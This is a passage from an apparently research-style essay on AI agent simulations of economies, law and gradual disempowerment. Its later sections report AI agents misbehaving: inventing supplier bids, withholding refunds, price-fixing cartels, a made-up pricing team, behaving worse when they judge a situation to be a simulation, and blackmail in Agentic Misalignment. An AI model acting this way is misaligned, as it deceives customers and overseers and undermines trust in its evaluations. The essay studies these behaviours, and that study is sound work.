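A low labour share also wouldn't mean that people as a whole had lost out to AI, because income that doesn't go to workers goes to owners, who at present are people. Who those owners are matters a great deal, since capital is spread much more unevenly than wages, as the Boston Fed economists note. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor* that most Americans don't own enough capital to benefit. Kulveit and colleagues would add that a person who lives on dividends is no longer needed as a worker, and so has less leverage than their income suggests.

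### What money can't do in the town

Studying any of this requires a simulation with capital, meaning wealth that produces further income. The Pokhara town has very little. Its agents can work, shop, set prices and pay one another, but none of the actions that Regmi and colleagues describe lets an agent buy equipment, take out a bank loan or buy a share in a business. Agents who save only build up a bank balance.

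In a real economy, people can invest their savings and earn a return. Suppose two people each earn 100 a year. One saves 20 of it every year at a 5 percent return, and the other saves nothing. After 26 weeks, the saver has about 10, which brings in 0.50 a year. After 30 years, the saver has about 1,330, which brings in 66 a year on top of the wage. Adding investment to the town would therefore barely change a 26-week run, because the two people's incomes would still be nearly equal.

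Investment also changes how much labour firms need. A hotel that buys a cleaning robot will hire fewer cleaners for years, and its competitors may have to do the same. This is the central process in gradual disempowerment, and a simulated town can't show it when its businesses have nothing to invest in. The list of 762 businesses is also fixed, so no new firm can use cheaper AI labour to undercut them.

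Credit allows firms to do this before they have saved the money. A bank makes a loan by crediting the borrower's account with new money, which the borrower can spend on machines. If many borrowers fail at once, the damage spreads to the bank and its other customers. The Pokhara town's strict accounting made every rupee traceable, but it doesn't allow a bank to create money this way. The simulated coffee market charges interest on late payments, so toy economies can include simple debt, but they would need much more to show AI-run firms using loans to overtake their rivals.

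The simulated town also leaves out who owns the AI. Its agents keep their own wages, which is reasonable if they stand in for residents, but a real AI system can't legally own anything, so its earnings go to whoever owns or rents it. If a few investors own most of the AI, a switch from human to AI labour makes them rich and leaves everyone else with less, but if pension funds own most of it, many of the people who lose wages get some of the money back. The AI agents, prices and labour shares could be identical in both economies, so a researcher couldn't tell them apart by watching the agents.

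People also leave houses, firms and shares to their children, who may begin adult life so far ahead that others can't catch up through wages alone. A 26-week run is too short for any agent to inherit wealth that a parent spent forty years accumulating. A researcher could represent inheritance by giving agents unequal wealth at the start, and the Pokhara town does begin with a very unequal distribution. Such a run could show what agents do with an inherited advantage, but not how advantages grow from one generation to the next.

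Programmers could add all these features to a toy society. They would have to choose returns, lending rules and patterns of ownership, preferably by fitting them to real data, and each choice could determine the result.

### Changes slower than any run

In *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate*, Chen, Badshah and colleagues (2025) object to simulations whose tasks and rules never change. In a real society, people change their surroundings and are changed by them. Institutions break down, coalitions form and values drift, but simulations rarely include these processes. Chen and colleagues want agents to be able to change their roles, their norms and the world around them over long periods. They regard unpredictable results as a benefit. That is fair for exploration, but when everything can change at once, a researcher can't easily tell what caused the outcome.

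Legal change is one slow process that matters for gradual disempowerment. A government may take years to notice a new kind of market, write a rule for it and hear the first court case. Generational change is even slower. Someone who lost a career to AI at 50 remembers having had one, while a child born that year may grow up with different expectations and vote differently as a result.

AI models go through something like generations, because companies train each new model partly on text that people and earlier models have written. If AI agents start to do most of the trading and writing, later models will learn from the records of that economy. A habit such as matching competitors' prices could then become more common because new models would see more examples of it, or less common if companies noticed it and trained it away. The agents in the Pokhara town can store notes, but the model behind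 them never learns from what happens there. A researcher could imitate this loop by stopping a simulation every few simulated years, training the model further on the town's records and starting again. That would at least show whether such habits become more or less common under one method of training.

### Speeding up the clock

A simulation could cover years by having agents make decisions once a month instead of following them every hour. The Pokhara study used about 520,000 tokens per simulated hour, so ten years at that rate would take about 46 billion tokens, more than twice the total for all 91 runs. With monthly rounds, ten years would take only 120 rounds, or about 62 million tokens if each round used as many as a simulated hour. Using fewer tokens per round would also allow more seeds. Regmi and colleagues had planned 30 seeds per condition with one-week runs but ended up with nine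 seeds and two-week runs.

The simulation *Agentopia* covers ten years with 100 agents by using coarse units of time. It tracks well-being but not economic totals, so it doesn't show whether wealth or wages change realistically when time is divided this way.

Compression can plausibly work. Much slow change consists of occasional events separated by long quiet periods, which a simulation can skip. Schelling's board has no clock, and its result is still useful. For dealings among AI agents alone, the length of time simulated may hardly matter. If real agents adjusted their prices every second, they would get through 336 rounds in under six minutes, while the Pokhara town spread 336 hourly steps over two weeks.

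An agent that makes one decision a month has a different task from one that makes hundreds of small decisions. A language model asked for a monthly budget may produce a sensible one, with a realistic amount for restaurants, because its training data includes many budgets. If the same model chose what to do each hour, it might never go to a restaurant. The monthly simulation would then show more human-like spending but be a worse guide to what the agents do.

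Compression also requires the researcher to decide how fast each process runs relative to the others. Suppose that simulated firms change strategy once a month and voters choose a government every four years. The firms then change strategy 48 times between elections. If real AI-run firms change strategy every day, they do so about 1,460 times. A central question about gradual disempowerment is whether institutions can respond before people lose their leverage, and in this simulation the researcher's choice of step length would largely determine the answer.

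A researcher could easily test part of this by running the Pokhara town for 26 weeks with hourly decisions and again with monthly ones, with many seeds each, and comparing the final wealth rankings. If the rankings agreed, monthly decisions would be a reasonable substitute for hourly ones in studying that outcome over half a year. For longer periods, the researcher would again be extrapolating, as with the two-week correlation, unless someone paid for an hourly run of the same length.

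## What is lost when there is no law to enforce?

Institutions can respond in time only if the simulation includes them. Most toy agent societies have rules that their builders wrote into the software, but no one in them investigates breaches, argues over what a rule means or collects fines. This omission could matter a great deal, because in some experiments the rules of a market have affected the outcome more than the traders have.

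### Random traders in a well-run auction

The best-known of these experiments grew out of a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. Students wrote programs that traded with one another, and they asked their teacher, the economist Shyam Sunder, to enter one too. Sunder recalls in *The importance of structural rationality* (2023) that he and his colleague Dan Gode wrote theirs in one line of code. Their sellers asked a random price between their cost and $200, and their buyers bid a random price between zero and what the good was worth to them. These "zero-intelligence" traders had no memory, learned nothing and did not try to maximise profit.

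The traders used a continuous double auction, in which buyers and sellers can call out prices at any time and a trade happens when a bid meets an asking price. A market's efficiency is the traders' total gain as a share of the largest total they could have made. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, reported that their random traders, which were barred from trading at a loss, came close to 100 percent. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, puts both these traders and business students trading by hand at about 99 percent. Random traders that could trade at a loss reached about 90 percent at most. Gode and Sunder were convinced that they had made a programming error, but months of searching turned up many bugs and none that changed the result.

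Avoiding losses doesn't explain such high efficiency alone. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) gives an example in which five buyers value a good at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. If the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on, nobody loses, but each trade gains only 1 and the total is 5. The highest possible total is 15, reached when the three buyers with the highest values trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs and the others stay out. The auction pushes traders towards this outcome because only the highest bid and the lowest asking price count at any moment. Even when bids are random, a buyer who values the good at 10 tends to bid more than one who values it at 2.

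The result is weaker for prices than for efficiency. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) shows that when supply and demand are asymmetric, the random traders' average price can be far from the price economic theory predicts. Suppose many sellers can all supply the good at a cost of 50, so competition should push the price down to 50. Random sellers never ask for less than 50 and usually ask for more, so the average price is above 50. When Cliff and Bruten gave the traders a very simple way to learn, prices came much closer to those in human markets.

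*Artificial Institutions* repeats the idea with language models. It changed only the trading rules and kept the values, costs and instructions of four AI buyers and four AI sellers fixed.

| Trading rules | Efficiency, average of four models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone submits a sealed price and the software matches them | 88.6% | 100.0% | 63.8% |
| Continuous double auction, one turn each | 71.5% | 35.2% | 81.4% |
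| Sellers post prices and buyers choose | 66.5% | 68.2% | 54.8% |
| Buyers post prices and sellers choose | 66.2% | 59.8% | 51.1% |
| Random pairs each make one proposal | 56.4% | 81.0% | 33.2% |

Changing the rules changed average efficiency by 32 percentage points, while changing the model changed it by 24 when each model's results are averaged over the five sets of rules. The rules therefore mattered somewhat more than the choice of model, but neither alone predicts efficiency well, since Gemini's agents performed perfectly under one set of rules and poorly under another.

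The rules also determined who gained more. Buyers got 83.7 percent of the gains when sellers posted the prices and 14.3 percent when buyers posted them. A researcher asking whether AI sellers exploit their customers could get either answer by choosing the trading rules.

### A line of code and a law

Gode and Sunder described their ban on losses as a discipline the market imposes on traders. Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that no market could impose it. An auctioneer has good reason to stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has. But the auctioneer doesn't know what the good is worth to her, and has no reason to care if she overpays. To enforce the ban, officials would have to interrogate buyers, search them and confiscate their spare cash, and buyers could still lie. Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that the ban is really an assumption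 that traders behave sensibly. Sunder thinks this assumption is so weak that it hardly differs from the limits markets do impose.

In the simulation, the ban was a line of code that worked every time and took no time or money to enforce. To enforce a real law, somebody has to notice a breach, an official has to decide whether the wording covers it, a court may have to agree, and somebody has to collect the penalty. Each step takes time and money, and each can go wrong.

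Enforcement costs money, and a limited budget can change whether firms obey a rule. As an invented example, suppose a firm gains 100,000 dollars by breaking a rule and pays a fine of 400,000 if an inspector catches it. Inspectors can check 50 firms a year. If there are 100 firms, the chance of getting caught is one-half and the expected fine is 200,000, so breaking the rule doesn't pay. If cheap AI labour raises the number of firms to 300 and the inspectors' budget stays the same, the chance falls to one-sixth and the expected fine to about 67,000. Breaking the rule now pays, even though the law hasn't changed. A simulation would miss this effect if it had no inspectors or made breaking the rule impossible.

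### A state with no way out

*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a good example of how much a fixed rule can contribute to an impressive result. Nine agents were given land and food and could farm, trade or rob one another. They ran on GPT-3.5, now a very old model. At first, more than 60 percent of their actions were robberies. In all four baseline runs, every agent eventually submitted to the same ruler. This took until day 21 in the run that the paper describes in detail. Robbery then fell, and farming and trade increased. Dai and colleagues compare this to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's theory that people escape a war of all against all by handing power to a sovereign.

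An agent under attack could resist or concede. Conceding created a permanent contract that let the robber take the agent's food or land at will in return for protection from others. The software also prevented subordinates from refusing their superiors' demands. Because agents had no way to leave these contracts, submission could only accumulate.

Hobbes had to explain why people would keep obeying a ruler after promising to, but in this experiment the software guaranteed obedience. The experiment shows that GPT-3.5 agents will sometimes accept a permanent master, but not whether a state would last if its subjects could rebel. Other settings also affected whether and when a ruler emerged. When agents could remember only one day, a ruler took more than 90 days on average to emerge, and when the researchers restricted the model to its most likely responses, a ruler emerged later or not at all.

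### Letting the agents write the laws

Another well-known simulation, GovSim, gives agents a common resource but no way to force anyone to share it. In one version, they fish in a lake that holds up to 100 units of fish. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), the fish left after each round double, up to that limit, and the lake collapses if fewer than 5 units are left. If five agents take 10 units each, 50 remain and the lake is full again next round. If they take 12 each per round, 40 remain after the first round and grow to 80, 20 remain after the second and grow to 40, and the agents empty the lake in the third.

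*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) found that most models of the time destroyed the shared resource, and that even the best had a survival rate below 54 percent. Talking helped the agents, but they couldn't make a binding agreement. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that the agents also all had the same role and the same right to fish, and then introduces one agent with the right to seize everything left in the pool.

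*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) repeats the fishing game with eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and lets the agents make laws. Agents write each law as a short computer program. The software tests it on a copy of the lake and shows voters its likely effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically in every later round. Laws can limit catches, impose penalties, move money between accounts or expel a member. Each agent needs seven units of fish a round, and one that can't cover a shortfall from its savings leaves the game for good.

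The table gives the share of 40 runs in which the lake lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved. Agents whom the others voted out do not count as starved.

| Supply of fish | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| More than five agents need | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Just enough over the whole game | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too little for five agents | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Lawmaking seems to have helped when fish were plentiful, but the evidence is fairly weak. The difference is statistically significant by itself, but not after correcting for the six comparisons Rehm made. When fish were scarce, the power to make laws barely helped.

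The agents proposed laws that could have saved the group. Bills whose preview named the agents to be expelled made up 17 percent of all proposals, but only 1.6 percent of these bills passed. When one agent could enact laws alone, every expulsion bill took effect, but the success rate with too little fish rose only to 15 percent, which could be chance. Starting with 100 units in a shared treasury raised the rate to 27.5 percent, and all five agents survived in ten of the eleven successful runs. Letting the models reason at length before deciding also raised it to 27.5 percent, but all of those successes involved an expulsion.

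Rehm then took one law and changed when it would expel an agent. When the expulsion was immediate and the preview named the victim, 8 percent of votes were in favour. When the expulsion would come only in a later crisis, so that the preview named nobody, 55 percent were. Two-thirds of the voters who saw the delayed version mentioned the expulsion when they explained their vote, so they weren't simply confused. This matters for anyone who plans to let AI agents vote on rules or advise people who vote on them, because laws that gradually reduced people's influence would probably not name their victims either. But the experiment tested only one law in one game, and its voters were AI agents, so it can't show how human voters would react.

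These laws are still more like code than real laws. Nobody has to detect overfishing, because the software records every catch. No agent can hide fish, bribe an inspector or argue that a catch limit doesn't apply to it. The agents also can't change the voting system, though Rehm lists constitutional amendments among the additions that might change the results.

### Simulated judges

*Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds some of what is missing by having language models act as lawmakers, judges and enforcers. A judge decides whether an action broke an existing law, and a separate part of the system sets the penalty. A corruption setting randomly changes some verdicts. From time to time, the lawmaker reviews the cases agents have brought, particularly those that no law covered, and may add, change or repeal a law.

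Wang and colleagues used this system to simulate disputes over the exploitation of workers. They report a cat-and-mouse game like the one between real employers and regulators, and conclude that a transparent legal system that works well protects vulnerable people better. This is plausible, but it partly follows from the design, because the lawmaker's task is to check whether the law adequately protects the agents who complain. Courts can fail in the simulation, but the researchers set the probability of corruption, so the stronger side can't make them fail on purpose. An employer can't, for example, make corruption more likely by paying more.

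A larger experiment tested whether the threat of punishment deters crime. It gave 10,000 agents a tempting situation, such as a chance to shoplift or a quarrel in a bar, and had each agent choose among two legal responses and one illegal one. The harsher the consequences described in the prompt, the fewer agents chose the crime. This shows how the models respond to a written description of punishment, but it is weak evidence of how they would respond to enforcement, because none of the agents had ever seen anyone get caught.

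Wang and colleagues also compared the agents' choices with real crime rates. With the model Qwen2.5-72B, 0.25 percent of agents committed the assault in one developed country, where the real rate is 0.26 percent. With Llama 3.3-70B, 12 percent did, and the simulated rate was more than 40 times the real one in all four countries. Wang and colleagues suggest that poorer countries record too few crimes, but underrecording there can't explain such a large error in the two rich countries. Even the close match is hard to interpret. The simulated rate is the share of agents who turn violent in one particular quarrel, while the real rate is recorded assaults per person, which also depends on how often people quarrel.

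### Errors in both directions

Leaving the law out of a simulation can make AI look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic's price-matching sellers faced no competition authority, and Emergence World had a constitution but nobody to enforce it. In a real economy, some of the harm in these simulations would lead customers to sue, regulators to impose fines, and voters to demand new laws when the old ones fail.

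Leaving law out of a simulation can also hide harm, because the law protects the property of those who gain the most. A firm that runs almost entirely on AI needs courts to enforce its contracts and police to guard its data centres. If its success ruins thousands of people, the same courts and police will stop them from seizing its machines. In a simulation without law, poor agents may be able to rob rich ones, which limits how unequal the society can become. The real economy could become more unequal than the simulated one because its laws prevent such robbery.

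Those who gain can also change the law, and according to the gradual disempowerment argument, they are likely to. A firm might lobby for a smaller inspection budget. In the earlier example, that cut would make breaking the rule profitable even if the number of firms stayed at 100.

If a researcher runs the same economy once with no law and once with perfect enforcement, the real outcome may not lie between the two results. Assuming that it does would be reasonable if law could only reduce harm. But if law can also protect the winners, or if the winners can rewrite it, the real outcome may be worse for most people than either run.

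### When property rights are the question

Some people reject the idea of gradual disempowerment because they expect property rights to hold. People who own shares in AI companies would then keep an income, and some influence, even if nobody needed their work. Douglas expects that property rights won't protect people this way by default, and he complains that many existing models take such rights for granted. He wants researchers to treat property rights as something that can change, along with money, legal rights in general and basic norms such as the one against aggression.

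A simulation in which no agent can touch another's account assumes that property rights hold, so if people keep their wealth in it, that is not evidence against Douglas. Rehm's lake is a better test because a majority can vote to take money from one member and give it to another. Bills to support poorer members made up 29.5 percent of proposals, and almost a quarter of them passed. But the voting system is fixed, and the dispute over gradual disempowerment is partly about whether people's votes will keep their power.

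Douglas suggests studying how power shifted in the past, for example during the fairly bloodless decline of the British aristocracy or the East India Company's rule in India. These cases could help researchers decide how easily a simulation's laws should change and who should be able to change them.

Li and Tao argue that institutions and other surroundings often influence collective behaviour more than conversations between agents do. The same population can behave differently under another voting system or stricter enforcement. If a policy works by making audits more frequent, a simulation without auditors can represent it only as a sentence in a prompt, and may miss a real effect or produce one that doesn't exist. Li and Tao don't test their argument with an experiment, but the trading results in *Artificial Institutions* support it.

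Li and Tao also discuss the worry that detailed institutions would bring back the rigidity of older simulations, with AI agents merely narrating an outcome the rules had already determined. This is a serious problem for a simulation of changing law, because somebody has to decide how much influence a rich agent can buy, and that number could determine the result. They reply that leaving institutions out just moves such assumptions into prompts and software, where they are harder to notice and test. If the price of influence is an explicit setting, other researchers can at least change it and run the simulation again.

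## Do AI agents behave the same when the consequences are real?

A fine deters a shopkeeper because she pays it with her own money, but an AI agent has no money of its own. In a simulation, a fine only lowers a number in a database, while in a real shop, the agent's principal (the person or company it acts for) pays it. "High stakes" can therefore mean either that the principal has a lot to lose or that the agent acts as though somebody does.

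AI agents often believe that their actions have real consequences when they don't, or the reverse. "Believe" is shorthand here for what an agent's words and actions take for granted. An agent may treat an imaginary customer with as much care as a real one, or treat a real company's computers as part of an exercise. Its behaviour depends on the information it receives and how it interprets that information. If an owner connects an agent to a bigger bank account without telling it, the agent will carry on as before and its mistakes will cost more.

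### What real money does to people

Economists have long debated whether people in experiments behave differently when they play for real money. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments that offered no, low or high pay for performance. Most often, higher pay didn't change average performance, though it usually made the results less varied. It did improve performance in tasks where effort leads to better answers. People also tended to be less generous and take fewer risks when the money was real.

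Some effects appear only when the sums are very large. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. People often reject unfair offers, and earlier experiments had found that they kept doing so when the stakes rose substantially. *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues, 2011) raised the stakes much further in villages in north-east India, using sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees, the largest worth most of a year's wages. The experiment also encouraged the first player to make low offers. As the sums grew, people became less likely to reject an offer of the same percentage. At 20,000 rupees, only one of 24 people rejected the offer.

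So an experiment that pays people small sums is often a fair guide to how well they perform a task, but a worse guide to how they treat each other when a lot is at stake. Neither finding carries over directly to AI agents, because paying a language model doesn't make it richer. For the model, a payment of 20 rupees and one of 20,000 differ only in the text of the prompt. It may still act more cautiously with the larger sum, since people in its training data are careful with large amounts of money, but researchers would have to measure that for each model.

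### A simulated year in the vending business

The closest comparison between simulated and real stakes comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that has AI agents run both simulated and real businesses. In its simulation, an agent manages a vending machine for a year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which the agent orders stock, sets prices and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to take advantage of it. It also has to handle failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds. TechFeed reports that each agent starts with $500 and is scored only on its final bank balance. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

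Scores from 2025 are now out of date. In late July 2026, Claude Opus 5 took first place with an average final balance of $11,182 over five runs. That is more than 20 times its starting money, but only about 18 percent of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a person could earn with a strong strategy.

*Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that Opus 5 invented bids from rival suppliers, broke truces and ignored refunds. In the Arena version of the test, where several agents compete and can email each other, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026). Sol finished that round with about $7,400 and Opus 5 with about $7,000.

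Days earlier, Anthropic had announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both findings could be right, because the measured rate of deception depends on the situations tested. A business simulation that rewards only the final balance gives an agent more reason to deceive than most conversations do.

### The same trade with real customers

Andon Labs has also put agents in charge of real businesses since early 2025, at first mostly in the offices of AI companies.

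| Business | AI model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, spring 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Lost money over about a month |
| Seven office vending machines, by August 2025 | Six different models | Over $14,000 in sales but no meaningful profit |
| Office machines in San Francisco, New York and London, late 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5 | Few loss-making weeks by the end |
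| Andon Market, a San Francisco shop, from April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its opening | Still losing money in September |
| Café in Stockholm, from spring 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, then GPT-5.5 | Lost 6,000 (currency not stated) under Gemini, and apparently did better under GPT |

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first shop as a small fridge with some baskets on top. Employees ordered from the agent through Slack, a chat program, and soon talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. The agent sold cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal, for less than it had paid. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25 percent off when they were almost all of its customers. The agent announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It also passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online.

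PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* reports that agents did better in simulation than in a real shop, and attributes the difference to unpredictable customers. The agents running the other office machines had similar trouble. In Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025*, one agent sells a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and offers another customer a Tesla Cybertruck for $1.

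By the end of 2025, newer models had largely stopped losing money. Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) attributes much of the improvement to better tools and to a rule that the agent must check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. But customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, which may explain some of the improvement.

Employees then tried other tricks. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and the agents agreed until a colleague told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. During a vote on a name for the AI chief executive, another employee persuaded the shopkeeper that a man called Mihir had been elected to the job. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* manipulated their machine into giving away its entire stock.

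The businesses that opened in 2026 are more ambitious. For Andon Market, the company signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna up to $100,000 to create a profitable shop. Luna got the shop ready for opening day but did not schedule any staff (SFist, 2026). In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the policy it had written, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* reports that the shop loses money but its employees are satisfied. In Stockholm, the café's agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, according to an account quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026).

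Only some of these failures depended on real customers. A simulated kitchen could also lack a stove, and a simulated agent can also forget its own policy. But the discounts, the onion contract and the false election came from people who invented a new approach when an old one stopped working. To reproduce them, a simulation's designer would have had to think of each trick in advance.

### Generous in the shop, ruthless in the simulation

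The agents' misconduct in these real shops also differed from their misconduct in simulations. In 2025, Andon Labs found that nearly all its agents' lies were meant to please a customer. When a customer wanted to know who made sure prices were fair, one agent made up a four-person pricing team, and gave their names when asked. In the simulations, agents have lied to suppliers and fixed prices to make more money.

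This evidence doesn't establish that agents behave better when real people are involved. The generous agents mostly ran on older models than the ruthless ones. The first shop had no rival AI business to form a cartel with, and its customers kept pushing it towards generosity. To isolate the effect of real stakes, a researcher would have to put the same model in both settings with the same opportunities.

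The real businesses were also partly staged. In the first shop, the email tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs secretly played the wholesaler. For the later machines, human staff completed the agents' purchases, so when someone impersonated an Andon Labs employee and got an agent to offer MacBooks for $5, nobody placed the order. The agent that sold $50,000 of credit later asked Andon Labs for advice and cancelled orders from that sale. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs has built protections for the human workers into its newer businesses.

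These safeguards limit what people can lose, but they don't necessarily change whether the agent believes its situation is real. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post from the shop's first two weeks, Luna contrasts its situation with a simulation and says it has "real employees, real consequences". Andon Market is therefore fairly good evidence of how a model behaves when it takes its situation to be real.

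### Agents that notice the simulation

Agents in the vending simulation sometimes mention that they are in a simulation. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes the model Claude Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment to a customer because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". The payment was a refund for a defective item, according to *Vending-Bench*, a conference talk by the company's co-founder Petersson (2026). An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed to refund an expired Snickers bar but never paid. It also indicated that it knew it was in a simulation, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*.

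In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude. But Andon Labs found that a larger share of its emails were about coordination as well.

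Fable 5's awareness that it was in a simulation may not have caused any of this. In one run, it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered it under the name "market stabilization". An agent that was going to collude anyway could mention the simulation as an excuse. Fable 5 also refused to commit insurance fraud when Andon Labs tried to make it, even though no real insurer would have lost money. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation.

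Models can also often tell tests from ordinary use when a researcher asks them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) examined this with 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 92 percent for the human comparison group. Both people and models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on transcripts of chats.

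Those models are now old, and newer ones are probably better at this. This ability also differs from recognising a famous experiment, which the models in the PIMMUR audit did in about two-thirds of cases. An agent that has never read about a vending simulation may still notice signs that it is in one, such as suppliers who answer within seconds at three in the morning.

### Errors in either direction

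An agent that suspects a test may behave better or worse than it would if the consequences were real, so researchers can't treat the misconduct they see in a simulation as an upper limit on real misconduct.

In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. They asked it to consider whether the situation was real before it acted. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that the situation was a test.

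A model may take "simulation" to mean that nobody will get hurt, so a refund doesn't matter, and "test" to mean that somebody is watching, so blackmail is a bad idea. The prompts that describe a toy society can suggest either, so the same agent might treat simulated citizens carelessly under one description and with conspicuous kindness under another.

It is dangerous for AI agents to mistake reality for a simulation. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that Claude models had acted recklessly on real systems after being told they were in a simulation.

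Simulations can also overestimate or underestimate how competent agents are, which matters to gradual disempowerment because firms will replace people only where agents do the job well enough. A simulation without hagglers and impostors makes an agent look more capable than it is. But a company that deploys an agent can add checks after each failure, as Andon Labs and Anthropic did with their vending machines, so a simulation with fixed tools may underestimate how well the agent will do a year later.

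### What researchers can do about it

Researchers can make the stakes small but real, so that actual people gain or lose something. Anthropic did this in Project Deal, where agents traded real goods, and Andon Labs does it with shops. But thirty shops with Andon Market's budget would need up to $3 million, and thirty is still too few to rule out an occasional failure. The Indian villages are a reminder that behaviour with small sums may not predict behaviour with large ones. Shops at AI companies also have unusual customers. Andon Labs reports that people try to trick the agents several times a day at each site, and concedes that this may make the shops less realistic.

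A much easier method, which needs only transcripts, is to sort existing runs by whether the agent said its situation was a test or real, as Lynch and colleagues did. But this can't establish that the agent's belief caused its behaviour. Some runs may have contained more obvious signs of a test and also given the agent fewer reasons to blackmail anyone, and a model may not mention its suspicions at all.

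Researchers would get better evidence by randomly telling half the agents that the business is live and the other half that it is simulated, if the agents believed what they read. They would have to lie to half the agents and check whether those agents believed it. They should also keep every run disconnected from real systems, because agents that believe nothing is real have one less reason to be careful.

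Andon Labs has tried copying a real business at a chosen moment and continuing the copy as a simulation, so that the agent remembers months of real work and researchers can repeat the same test. Petersson reports that a listener to one of the company's AI-run radio stations asked for a song closely associated with Nazi marches, and a Gemini agent played it. The researchers replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90 percent of trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. At the 95 percent confidence level, a model that refuses all 25 times could still have a true failure rate of up to 11 percent.

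According to Petersson, copied agents seem much less aware of being in a simulation, especially in the first few turns. The method is therefore well suited to testing a single decision, such as whether to play a song. It is less suited to simulating a decade, because every customer the agent meets after the copy is simulated, and the agent sees more and more signs that it is in a simulation.

Field data, meaning records from agents that companies already use, involve real customers, but it is hard to tell what caused the results. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covered the Stockholm café's first two weeks. A few months later, the café had lost money, and Andon Labs replaced Gemini with GPT. The café then seemed to do better, but Petersson doesn't think the two periods are easy to compare, because Gemini had the benefit of the opening publicity. GPT was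 harder to exploit than Gemini, which had given a customer a 99 percent discount, but it also refused a free item to someone who offered to advertise the café to 17,000 followers.

The café's records also misled its own manager. When Andon Labs asked GPT to justify the opening hours, it checked past sales and concluded that the hours were ideal because the café had sold nothing outside them, even though the café had never been open at any other time.

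## What changes when real people are on the other side?

The café in Stockholm had human customers who could haggle with its manager or go elsewhere. Most small simulated societies of AI agents have no people in them, which is a serious problem for research on gradual disempowerment. Disempowerment is a relation between people and the employers, markets and governments around them, so researchers can measure only a substitute for it in a society without people.

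Researchers use several substitutes. Experiments that do include people often rely on them too, because influence is hard to observe directly.

| What researchers measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| The share of income that goes to wages | Influence that people have as owners or voters, and leverage they lose while their pay holds steady |
| Customers' welfare, calculated from values the researcher assigned | Whether real customers want those things, notice a loss or do anything about it |
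| Votes and proposals by agents playing citizens | Whether real citizens would turn out, and whether anyone would respect the result |
| Real people's ratings of fairness or satisfaction | Losses that people don't notice |
| How often real people accept an agent's suggestions | Whether they agree or have just stopped checking |

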